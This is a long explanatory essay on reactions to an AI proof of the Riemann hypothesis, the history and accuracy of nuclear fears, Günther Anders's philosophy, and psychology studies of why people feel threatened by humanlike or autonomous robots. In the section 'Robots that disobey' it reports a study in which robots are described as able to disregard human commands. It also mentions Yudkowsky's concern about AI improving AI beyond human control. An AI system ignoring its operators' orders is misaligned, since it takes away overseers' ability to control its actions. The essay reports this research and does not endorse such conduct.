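Mathematicians had to take this question seriously in 2026. De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May. The AI company OpenAI released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics in September and solutions to hundreds of other open questions in October. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude, followed on 20 November.

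The mathematician Kevin Buzzard sorted his colleagues' reactions to AI, a little uneasily, into the first four of the five stages of grief in a blog post, *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (Xena, 1 October 2026). He placed the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members promise not to publish AI-generated work, under denial. Peter Scholze, a member who holds the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, has said he will never use AI and will "die on that hill". Under bargaining Buzzard put a committee of senior mathematicians who asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models and to help pay for people to understand the results. He also knew a doctoral student who had been stuck on a step in a proof, saw ChatGPT solve it at the first attempt, and wondered what the point of it all was. Buzzard himself was excited about the future.

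He acknowledged that many people in these groups would deny that they were grieving. Some had joined the association because of what AI might do to the planet or to humanity. Calling a position a stage of grief explains why someone might hold it but does not show that it is wrong. Scholze's refusal may be a considered view of what mathematics is for.

After the Riemann proof the language became more personal. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compared the news to waking up to find that a mountain outside the bedroom window had vanished, and that other landmarks might follow. He thought people would remember it as the moment AI overtook humans in arguably the most difficult kind of thinking. Pagel (2026) used the subtitle of her essay *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* to call it an existential crisis. Cutts (2026) wrote in *AI is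 turning math into a science* that mathematicians had always been both telescope and astronomer, and that AI was separating the two. These worries are fairly purely ontological, and the people expressing them can say exactly which ability they had thought was theirs. But they are only a few writers, and nobody has shown how typical their worries are.

Much of the complaint about the AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was that people could not understand it. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of code for a computer to check, with only a four-page note in English. He wrote that the full text ran to more than 250,000 pages of "slop". *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted this figure was a joke and the real one was 60,000. Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett,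 *After the heroes*, 2026). A version of 76,000 lines appeared five days after the first, and Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that computer checks confirmed it.

Some people on social media accused mathematicians of moving the goalposts, since they had long given their greatest prizes for proving hard theorems and now insisted that the point was human understanding. On Xena, Buzzard conceded that the emphasis had changed but rejected the charge. William Thurston had argued in a famous 1994 essay that mathematics is about understanding, long before computers could compete. Scholze gave the example of elliptic curves, a kind of equation that number theorists study. When two mathematicians found a curve that broke the record on one measure, they explained it geometrically. The curves that have since broken their record came as equations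 without such an explanation, and Scholze felt that people had learnt nothing from them.

That defence passes the test because it came first. De Toffoli and Duede go further and propose that a proof should be something people can share and understand, so the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would hardly count as one. They are right that for most of history nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas behind it, but redefining "proof" would not make the hypothesis any less settled. Yates points out that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that began "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". The AI proof would establish all of them, whether or not anyone understood why the hypothesis is true.

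Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, would rather change what mathematicians reward. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, he called for less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on "proof digestion", the work of explaining a result, checking it and finding the right proof for it. In an interview a month before Alpöge's announcement, he said that mathematics was leaving a heroic age for an industrial one, and that "some things are being lost".

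Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could cause human extinction, drew a different lesson. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his comment that people had named this problem in advance, more often than any other, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035. Yudkowsky thought the methods behind the proof should work for anything that developers can definitely test, including "make AI better at making AI", the step Good's argument needs. A computer can check a proof with complete certainty, but it is much harder to check whether a change to an AI system has made it better in every way that matters. The proof is strong evidence that AI's abilities are growing faster than forecasters expected, but not direct evidence about whether people can control them.

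The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offered $1 million in 2000 for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, has not decided whether to pay. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

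## Which fears of the nuclear age proved justified?

Nuclear energy put few people out of work and did not rival human thinking. Yet Spencer Weart, a historian of physics, judged in *Images of nuclear energy* (1991) that it had provoked more emotion and public protest than any other technology. People had good reason to fear nuclear weapons, though many were wrong about how soon a war would come. They mostly overestimated how many people nuclear power stations would kill, and that mistake has probably caused deaths.

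### The new alchemists

In 1901 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy, working in Montreal, discovered that atoms of one radioactive element turn into atoms of another. As Weart tells it, Soddy blurted out that this was transmutation, the alchemists' word for turning base metal into gold. Rutherford begged him to call it something else: "They'll have our heads off as alchemists." Soddy ignored him, read up on the history of alchemy, and wrote that people who could transmute matter might thaw the poles and make the whole world a garden.

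He also frightened people in 1903 by describing the earth as a storehouse of explosives that needed only a suitable detonator. Rutherford reportedly joked that some fool in a laboratory might accidentally blow up the universe. Neither man had any evidence for this, and Moynihan, in *The fear of a nuclear fire that would consume Earth*, describes such remarks as showmanship by scientists who wanted attention for a field barely a year old. The idea still spread. In 1909 the geologist John Joly suggested that such explosions might explain the new stars that sometimes flare up in the sky, and others wondered whether these were planets whose inhabitants had made a mistake in the laboratory. When an engineer in Sheffield boasted in 1924 that he was about to crack the atom, he received letters begging him to stop.

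H. G. Wells had read Soddy. In his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), which introduced the phrase "atomic bomb", a world war leaves cities uninhabitable. The survivors then form a world government and use atomic power to bring peace and plenty. Weart points out that this is an alchemical plot. Alchemists believed that matter had to rot before it could become gold, and many thought this showed how a soul or a society might pass through ruin to a golden age. He argues that people associated such images with nuclear energy decades before anyone could release it, and that the images shaped later feelings about bombs and reactors. Crease, in *Nuclear fear revisited*, adds that the plots of nuclear disaster stories resemble some plots older than modern technology.

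The dates support the first half of Weart's thesis, since newspapers were writing about exploding planets long before anyone discovered nuclear fission in 1938. It is harder to show that these images caused the later fear. For decades they did at least as much to sell radioactivity as to make people fear it. By 1930 there were about 100 patent medicines containing radium, for complaints from warts to baldness. Something else must explain why people turned against radiation, and Weart himself attributes much of the change to the bomb. The French and the Germans also inherited much the same stories of alchemists and mad scientists, yet France went on to get most of its electricity from reactors while Germany closed all of its own, so the old stories probably explain the form of nuclear fear better than its strength.

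### "The merest moonshine"

On 11 September 1933 Rutherford, then the most famous nuclear physicist in the world, reviewed 25 years of work on transmutation at a scientific meeting in Leicester. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in *Nature*, recorded his warning that hopes of getting power from transmutation were "the merest moonshine". In one account of his words he spoke only of the means then available, but in another he doubted that people would ever control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value.

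Backreaction's *Advent calendar 23* (2011) defends Rutherford, who was discussing experiments in which an accelerator fired protons at atoms. Nearly all the protons missed or bounced off, so the machine used vastly more energy than the few successful hits released. Running a power station this way would make about as much sense as fuelling an engine with antimatter made in a particle accelerator. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, Rutherford also feared that someone might release the energy of the nucleus before the world had learned to live in peace.

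Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that spring, read about the speech in a London newspaper. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates his answer to 12 September, the day after Rutherford spoke. While crossing a street, Szilard realised that nobody would need an accelerator if the reaction could keep itself going. Neutrons have no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel them. If an atom of some element split when it absorbed one neutron and released two, those two could split two more atoms, releasing four neutrons, and so on. In a large enough lump of the element, the reaction would grow very quickly.

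Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction. He suspected beryllium, partly because physicists had published a wrong figure for the mass of helium. He could not interest his colleagues in the idea, but he had read the novel *The World Set Free* the year before, and it helped him see how dangerous a chain reaction could be. In 1934 he applied for a patent on the idea and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

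Even after chemists in Berlin had split uranium, most physicists still doubted that a chain reaction could be achieved. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* recounts that when Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi about one, Fermi answered "Nuts!" and explained that he meant the possibility was remote, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi did not consider 10 per cent remote for something that might kill them. On 2 December 1942, Fermi's team in Chicago started the first sustained chain reaction.

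Rutherford was right about every method he knew, but wrong to assume that no others were possible. Soddy had no basis for his warnings when he made them, but forty years later they proved roughly correct about cities. But historians tell Szilard's story because he succeeded, and they have little reason to write about people whose ideas failed.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

Soddy's planetary explosion became a practical question in 1942. Edward Teller, a physicist helping to plan the American bomb, suggested that its heat might make atoms in the air fuse and release more heat, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* describes how he took the worry to colleagues, including Hans Bethe, the leading authority on fusion. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton,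 who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, recalling his alarm: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind.

In a secret report of August 1946, LA-602, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the reasons for thinking that a nuclear explosion could not ignite the atmosphere. Like fire in a damp log, a fusion reaction in air would spread only if the burning part passed on heat faster than it lost it. Most of the air is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei repel each other so strongly that they fuse only if they collide at enormous speed, which requires an enormous temperature. But heat also speeds up the electrons in the air, and fast electrons give off X-rays when they pass close to nuclei. Air is nearly transparent to these rays, so they carry energy out of the hot region before it can heat the next layer.

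Konopinski and his colleagues therefore compared the rate at which fusion would add energy with the rate at which the rays would remove it. Where they lacked measurements, they chose the more dangerous figure. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse about as readily as their size would allow, and that all the fusion energy stays where it is released. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, though by a factor of only about 1.6 at around a hundred billion degrees, where the margin was narrowest. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature, and if one did, the electrons would lose still more energy by colliding with the light around them.

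The three physicists still called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complicated and rested on few experiments. In 1979, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated what it would take to ignite the oceans. The sea would need twenty times more deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, than it has, and igniting it would take a bomb of 20 million megatons, compared with about 50 megatons for the largest ever exploded.

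This fear was false but reasonable, since the calculation took a few physicists some weeks and everything was at stake. In 1946, before the Americans exploded a bomb under water, the physicist Percy Bridgman complained that the arguments for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the danger of a hydrogen bomb lay in human behaviour rather than in physics.

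Physicists' calculations were not always right. In the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll in March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb yielded 15 megatons, although its designers had expected about 6. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would take almost no part in the reaction.

### Fallout and the human race

Dust from Castle Bravo fell on Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Moynihan remarks that none of the people who had imagined burning planets clearly foresaw fallout. That is nearly true, but Wells had imagined ruined cities that remained poisonous, and in March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, warned the British government that the wind would spread radioactive material from a bomb and kill civilians.

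Protests against nuclear testing began in Japan and spread around the world, and some mothers worried about giving their children fresh milk, which could contain radioactive strontium. Weart thinks people protested about fallout partly because they could do nothing about nuclear war. He notes that the protests died away after a 1963 treaty moved most tests underground, even though the bombs remained.

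Fallout harmed people. Steven Simon, André Bouville and Charles Land of the US National Cancer Institute estimated in 2006 that radioactive iodine from the Nevada tests would cause about 49,000 cases of thyroid cancer in the United States, though the number could be as low as 11,000 or as high as 212,000. Most people survive thyroid cancer. Children took in much of this iodine by drinking milk. Mothers were right to worry about milk, but their fears were mostly about a different radioactive element.

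In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which Albert Einstein had signed a few days before his death. The eleven scientists and thinkers who signed it warned that a war with many hydrogen bombs might end the human race, killing a minority quickly and the rest slowly through radiation. They admitted that experts were unsure how far the radioactive dust would travel, but added that those who knew most were the gloomiest. Because they doubted that any ban on the bomb would hold in wartime, they called on governments to give up war itself.

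Few researchers now expect fallout alone to kill everyone. They worry more about soot from burning cities, which could block sunlight and ruin harvests for years if enough of it reached the upper atmosphere. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that more than five billion people could starve after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia. Other modellers, including a team at Los Alamos that studied a smaller war between India and Pakistan, think much less soot would rise so high. Either way, hundreds of millions of people could die. The signatories were right about the scale of the danger, but it is still unclear whether nuclear war could cause human extinction.

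### Near misses

Predictions that nuclear war was coming soon proved wrong. In 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow called it a certainty that some of the bombs would go off within ten years. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945.

Nuclear war has sometimes been close. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. By several accounts, its captain thought war might have begun and wanted to ready a nuclear torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, talked him out of it. In November 1979, someone ran a training exercise on a live American warning system, and screens showed a huge Soviet attack until officers found that the radars had detected nothing. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite registered sunlight on clouds as American missiles.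 Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he doubted that the Americans would start a war with only five missiles.

Accidents also came close to causing disaster. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. An engineer who later reviewed the case concluded that a single low-voltage switch in one of them had prevented a catastrophe. In 2014 Chatham House, a British research institute, described thirteen cases between 1962 and 2002 in which it thought error or misunderstanding might have led someone to use a nuclear weapon.

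People draw opposite lessons from these cases. Defenders of nuclear deterrence can point out that in each of them somebody checked, or a safeguard worked. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied American accidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), found that safeguards often interacted in ways their designers had not expected, and that military organisations were slow to learn from their failures. Witnesses also embellish their stories over the years, and governments keep other incidents secret, so nobody knows how many there have been.

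### What survival shows

Eighty years without nuclear war is weak evidence that the risk was small. If the chance of war had been 1 per cent in every year since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been 0.99 to the power of 77, or about 46 per cent, so avoiding war would have been nearly as likely as not. At a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding war would have been about 93 per cent, and at 5 per cent a year, about 2 per cent.

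The absence of nuclear war is good evidence against a risk as high as Snow claimed. It does little to show whether the risk was tolerable or high enough that war would probably break out within a lifetime or two. The evidence is also subject to a selection effect, because a war that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it.

People's fear also changed the risk. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy worried that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today, partly because most countries have promised, under a treaty of 1968, not to build nuclear weapons. Kennedy's forecast may have been wrong partly because governments acted on it, in which case its failure doesn't show that he was foolish to worry. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications line. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986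 to about 12,000 because of arms treaties and the end of the Cold War. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

### From welcome to dread

Civil nuclear power began with far more hope than fear. After Hiroshima, journalists and scientists often described a choice between destruction and an atomic golden age. In 1954 the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". Onusseit (2023), in *Demonized inventions*, recalls that West Germans in the 1960s saw nuclear power as a cheap and clean alternative to coal and oil. Loud opposition there began only in 1975, when protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in the south-west. Many people became more afraid of reactors as they learned more about them, which is a counterexample to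 the idea that people always fear a new technology until they get used to it.

Weart explains the change as a transfer of fear. Bomb tests had made "radioactive" a frightening word, and around 1970 that fear shifted to reactors and their waste. Reactors also came to stand for remote authority. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and it gained a reputation for arrogance and secrecy. Many protesters were therefore opposing the people who ran the reactors as much as the machines. Weart also suggests that journalists, academics and other professional communicators led the opposition because they gained influence when industrial authorities lost it. Even if that is true, it doesn't show whether a reactor was safe. Neither does his choice of publisher, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which exists partly to promote nuclear energy.

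*Perception of risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, reviewed studies in which people rated dozens of hazards. In one, a group of League of Women Voters members and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of thirty activities and technologies. A group of experts ranked it twentieth, below swimming and riding a bicycle.

The groups also rated each hazard on such qualities as whether people choose the risk, whether they can control it, and whether scientists understand it. Slovic found that most of these ratings rose and fell together in two clusters. One, which he called dread, covers risks that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly shared. The other covers risks that are new, invisible, slow to take effect and poorly understood. Nuclear power scored near the extreme on both. The experts agreed that it had these qualities, but their overall judgement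 of risk followed expected annual deaths, while other people's followed dread.

Slovic did not conclude that the public was simply mistaken. Someone who knows that nuclear power kills few people in a normal year can still object that it might kill a great many in a bad one, or that those who would suffer never agreed to the risk. Reassurance seldom eases such worries. Weart mentions an expensive campaign in Taiwan in 1989 to win support for a new reactor. Surveys afterward suggested that the campaign had, if anything, made people more anxious.

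### Three accidents

In March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the reactor core melted. The reactor building contained almost all the radioactive material. People living nearby received, on average, less radiation than a chest X-ray gives, and most studies have found no deaths attributable to the accident.

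Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was far worse. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded during a test, and it had no strong outer building to contain the debris. Two workers died that night and 28 people died of radiation sickness within months. Thousands of children later developed thyroid cancer, largely because they drank contaminated milk, and about 15 of them had died by 2005.

Estimates of the remaining deaths from Chernobyl vary widely. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies expected up to 4,000 among the 600,000 people who had received the highest doses. In 2006 Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues estimated about 16,000 across Europe by 2065, with a plausible range of 6,700 to 38,000. A report for Green members of the European Parliament gave 30,000 to 60,000 worldwide. The estimates cover different populations, but all are based on the assumption that even a tiny dose carries a proportionately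 tiny risk of cancer. If so, a minute risk to each of several hundred million people adds up to thousands of deaths. Nobody can check the total directly, because hundreds of millions of Europeans will get cancer for other reasons.

In March 2011, a tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at Fukushima in Japan, and three of them melted down. The earthquake and tsunami killed about 18,000 people. Radiation has killed at most a handful, and the Japanese government has accepted one worker's death from lung cancer as related to it. But some 160,000 people left their homes, and officials attribute more than 2,300 deaths in the prefecture to the strain of the disaster and evacuation. Many of those who died were frail old people whom staff had hurriedly moved out of hospitals and nursing homes.

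It is hard to say whether the reactors or the fear of them killed these people. Some researchers now think most evacuees would have been safer at home. But the officials who ordered the evacuation did not know whether the accident would get worse, and they were lucky that the wind blew much of the radioactive material out to sea.

### Coal and the cost of closing reactors

The number of deaths from nuclear power means little without a comparison to other energy sources. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, a research site based in Oxford, calculated deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity, roughly what 150,000 Europeans use in a year. She put coal at 24.6 and nuclear power at 0.03. Her nuclear figure includes deaths from the Fukushima evacuation but only a few hundred deaths from Chernobyl. A critic could reasonably recalculate the rate with a higher Chernobyl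 toll, using the total of about 97,000 terawatt-hours that reactors had produced by 2021.

| Deaths assumed for Chernobyl | Nuclear deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| A few hundred | 0.03 |
| 4,000 | 0.07 |
| 16,000 | 0.19 |
| 60,000 | 0.64 |

Even on the highest of these estimates, coal is nearly forty times as deadly. The figure for coal is uncertain too, since it depends on models of how fine particles affect the heart and lungs, and a modern plant with good filters does much less harm than an old one. But only an enormous error would reverse the order. Coal smoke is familiar, and its victims die one at a time in hospital, where nobody can tell which deaths it caused. The publisher's summary of a later book by Weart draws a similar contrast with climate change, which has never aroused the dread nuclear energy does.

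When governments closed reactors, power companies burned more coal and gas. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated which German power stations would have run between 2011 and 2017 if the government had not begun shutting reactors after Fukushima. In a 2019 working paper, they concluded that air pollution from the extra burning killed about 1,100 people a year. In the version published in 2022, they lowered their estimate of the closures' total cost but still attributed most of it to deaths from air pollution. The closures may have helped wind and solar power grow, as their supporters argue, but the same wind turbines could have replaced coal if the reactors had kept running.

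Japan shut down all its reactors within about three years of the Fukushima accident and imported fuel to replace them, which made electricity more expensive. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that people then used less electricity and that more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with just over a quarter of Japan's population. Because an early count put deaths from the evacuation at 1,232, they concluded that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident. The official count of evacuation deaths has since almost doubled, so that conclusion now depends on how many extra deaths there were outside the 21 cities.

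These studies estimate deaths by comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened, so their exact numbers may be wrong. Still, both closures led to deaths that hardly anyone protested.

### What the death rates leave out

Opponents of nuclear power have good arguments about its waste. Spent fuel remains dangerous for many thousands of years, and most countries still keep it in ponds and casks meant for temporary storage. Its volume is small and it has harmed very few people so far, but no safety record can cover such a long period. Future generations would also bear the risk without getting any of the electricity.

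Proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, is a greater worry. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion in 1974 in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Plants that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. If civil nuclear programmes added a one-in-a-thousand chance of a war that killed 100 million people, the expected toll would be 100,000 deaths, more than the highest estimate for Chernobyl given above. No one knows the true figure, and it may be much smaller, because countries determined to build a bomb have usually done so without a power industry. This risk should still be counted, but figures for deaths per terawatt-hour leave it out.

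Critics also distrust averages based on two serious accidents. During the Fukushima crisis, the chairman of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission drew up a worst case for the prime minister in which people as far as 250 kilometres away, including those in Tokyo, might have to leave. That did not happen, and the reasoning about near misses with nuclear weapons also applies here. However, a reactor cannot explode like a nuclear bomb, and even an accident that forced Tokyo to evacuate would have been a national catastrophe rather than the end of civilisation.

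Fear may also have helped make reactors safe by forcing companies to build thicker walls and more backup systems. Fear is therefore a better reason to regulate reactors strictly than to close a sound one while coal plants are still running.

### Anders and the gap

Günther Anders, a German-Jewish philosopher who had escaped the Nazis, thought people were not nearly frightened enough. He published his main work in German in 1956, but it did not appear in English until 2025, as *The Obsolescence of the Human*. *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (Dawsey, 2026) explains the book's two central ideas, which Anders named after Prometheus, the Titan who stole fire for humankind.

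"Promethean shame" is the shame people feel when they compare themselves with the machines and goods they make. Anders took the idea from a visit to a technology exhibition in California in 1942, where he noticed a friend hiding his hands behind his back, as though they were too clumsy to be seen near such precise instruments. Anders thought the man was ashamed of having been born instead of manufactured. Unlike a product, which engineers design and can improve or fit with new parts, a body comes from chance, wears out and cannot be exchanged. He claimed that workers even longed to overcome their bodies' limits to keep up with their machines.

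The other idea, the "Promethean gap", concerns the bomb. People can now make things whose effects they cannot imagine, and do things too large for their feelings to take in. Anders summed this up in *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957) as "We humans are smaller than ourselves." In *Reflections on the H Bomb* (1956), he argued that a person can mourn one murder victim but not a million, and repent of one killing but not a massacre. Feeling therefore stops restraining people when the deed is largest, and bombing a city becomes easier than killing a neighbour. The division of labour makes this worse, since each person does one small job conscientiously and nobody experiences the whole as their own action. Anders saw the same thing in the Nazi death camps.

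The philosopher Günther Anders wrote to Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who had flown ahead to check the weather over Hiroshima and was tormented by guilt. Compact's *Günther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World* quotes one of the letters: "How should one repent 200,000?"

Anders offered no measurements, but psychologists have since found something like his gap. In an experiment that Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic published in 2007, people gave about twice as much money to one named hungry girl as to a campaign that used statistics to describe millions of hungry people. The donors' sympathy did not grow with the number of victims, though giving to charity is very different from bombing, and they may have thought they could do more for one child.

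Anders seems to contradict Weart, who thought nuclear fear went beyond what experience justified. But Weart made that complaint mainly about reactors, and he agreed that most people preferred to ignore the thought of a nuclear war. The same person can dread a nearby power station and hardly think about the missiles. Anders told his readers to "have the courage to be afraid", and to stretch their imaginations until their fear matched the danger. That is a lot to ask, and Konopinski and his colleagues did not need to picture the death of every living thing to work out whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Governments have also signed treaties without feeling what a million deaths would mean. Calculation can guide some decisions where imagination fails, though Anders would answer that people also used calculation to plan the bombing.

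Dawsey, who writes as a socialist, raises the different objection that if everyone suffers from the same gap, it becomes hard to ask who ordered the weapons and who profited from them. Anders said it would be absurd to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one. That is true for the people a bomb would fall on, but much less so for those who decide whether to build it.

### Survival, mastery and human standing

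Nuclear weapons did not threaten human uniqueness in the way that a chess computer did, because a bomb has none of the abilities, such as reasoning, speech and creativity, that people have thought of as theirs alone. When Bruce Mazlish extended Freud's list of blows to human pride in 1967, he added machines that resemble people but not the bomb. If anything, the bomb made humans more exceptional, since no other animal can destroy its world. Anders called people the first Titans and wrote that they had taken over a power they once attributed only to God, although they could only reduce things to nothing, not create from nothing.

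The bomb did change how he thought people should understand themselves. He divided history into three periods. In the first, all men are mortal. In the second, all men are "exterminable", as the camps had shown. In the third, mankind as a whole is exterminable. Earlier generations had expected to die within a human world that would outlast them and remember some of them, but after 1945 nobody could count on that. This is a fear about survival, but losing that expectation also makes individual death harder to bear.

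Promethean shame comes much closer to an ontological threat, and Anders's examples of it are precision instruments and manufactured goods rather than warheads. Old stories about forbidden knowledge also involve human standing, but the fear in them is that people will rise above their proper place. In a 1936 film that Weart describes, a mother scolds her scientist son, played by Boris Karloff, for tampering with "Secrets We Are Not Meant to Probe". Jefferson and the mathematicians of 2026, by contrast, were defending a place that a machine might take.

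Apart from death, Anders most feared the loss of human mastery over technology. Real Life's *Balance of Terrors* summarises his view that technology had replaced humanity as the subject of history, with people reduced to serving it. He rejected the usual description of the bomb as a means, because a means should disappear into its purpose and the bomb would destroy every purpose along with the world. He thought the danger would remain even if governments dismantled every warhead, because no one could destroy the knowledge of how to build another. In his view, people could only decide again each day not to use that knowledge.

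## Does a threat to human uniqueness make people fear machines?

Günther Anders got the idea of Promethean shame from watching a friend hide his hands at an exhibition. Psychologists have since found in experiments that people often dislike machines that come too close to being human, but most of these experiments used robots and measured unease or disapproval. There is far less evidence on whether the same feeling makes people expect AI to cause a catastrophe.

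### Robots that look human

People generally want their group to be clearly different from others, and they can be harsh towards outsiders who pass themselves off as members. Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016), in *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, applied this finding to humanity as a whole. They predicted that people would worry most about robots that could be mistaken for humans.

In the first study, 182 Italians looked at photographs of one robot. Some saw a mechanical robot, such as a four-legged machine used at the Fukushima power station. Others saw a humanoid, which has a roughly human shape but is obviously a machine, or an android, which is made to look exactly like a person. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the robot lessened the value of human existence, could damage relations between people, could easily be used for evil, and would soon control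 humans. In a second study, 51 psychology students, 49 of them women, rated all three kinds of robot. They also rated how much each kind blurred the line between humans and machines.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Mechanical | Humanoid | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to humans, first study | 2.19 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
| Damage to humans, second study | 2.78 | 3.08 | 4.16 |
| Blurs the human–machine line, second study | 1.73 | 2.72 | 4.47 |

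When Ferrari and colleagues controlled for blurring, the differences in perceived damage shrank but did not disappear, as one would expect if blurring partly caused the worry. Participants in the first study also thought androids had more of a mind, but that did not explain why they saw androids as more harmful. Another team later found the same pattern in three studies, where a robot's looks again mattered more than the mind people saw in it.

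A rating of 4 meant "neither agree nor disagree", so people in the first study tended to reject the four statements even about androids. They had seen only photographs. When 24 people met an android in an earlier study by other researchers, most of their comments included some positive feeling. The four statements mix a worry about human worth with worries about misuse and control, so the scale cannot separate an ontological threat from fear of losing control.

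Ferrari and colleagues also asked the students how highly they thought of humanity, and the answers made no difference to the results. If wounded pride made people feel threatened, the students who thought most highly of humanity should have felt most threatened. They did not, but 51 people are too few to settle the matter. The findings are also hard to apply to chatbots, which have no face or body.

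### Robots that disobey

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, studied robots' autonomy rather than their looks. They showed Americans a video of robots doing various tasks, and described the robots to some viewers as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to others as able only to obey. The first group saw robots in general as a greater threat to human identity. They also saw them as a greater "realistic" threat, meaning a threat to jobs, resources and safety. They were more hostile to robots and more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of threat helped to explain this hostility, but realistic threats often explained it better.

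People who don't care about human uniqueness can still object to a robot that can ignore orders, because it might hurt someone. People who already dislike a robot for practical reasons may also agree with any other complaint about robots on a questionnaire.

A robot's looks and abilities may combine to make people feel threatened. In a related 2016 experiment, Yogeeswaran and colleagues found that people felt more threatened after watching an android than after watching a humanoid, but only if the researchers had told them that such robots could outperform humans. This fits poorly with the idea that human looks alone are enough to cause alarm.

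The most direct evidence that belief in human uniqueness is linked to unease comes from a laboratory study of 125 people. They talked to a virtual-reality character that they believed was a fully autonomous system for assessing personality. Participants' attitudes to human uniqueness and their sense of control over the situation both predicted how threatened they felt. But this was a correlation, and participants felt threatened by a single machine that was assessing them at the time.

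### What people call essential

Psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then at Stanford University, noticed that people discussing AlphaGo's victories often turned to what AI still could not do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how they tested whether people did this to defend human identity. They listed ten attributes that people share with AI, such as using logic and remembering things, and ten that they considered distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed that most saw a small gap between humans and AI on the shared attributes and a large one on the distinctively human ones.

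About 800 people then read an article on either the AI revolution or the remarkable abilities of trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctively human attributes. Santoro and Monin called this the "AI Effect" and found it repeatedly in studies with about 5,000 people in all. Just mentioning that AI was advancing produced the effect.

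The researchers had also expected people to downgrade logic and the other shared attributes, but readers did not. They also put more weight on love and morality.

The experiments did not measure fear. The effect may not come from hurt pride either, since an article about what AI can do naturally makes readers think about how AI and people differ. Santoro and Monin also collected their data before ChatGPT became widely known. In a summary for SPSP, an association of social psychologists, they ask whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened.

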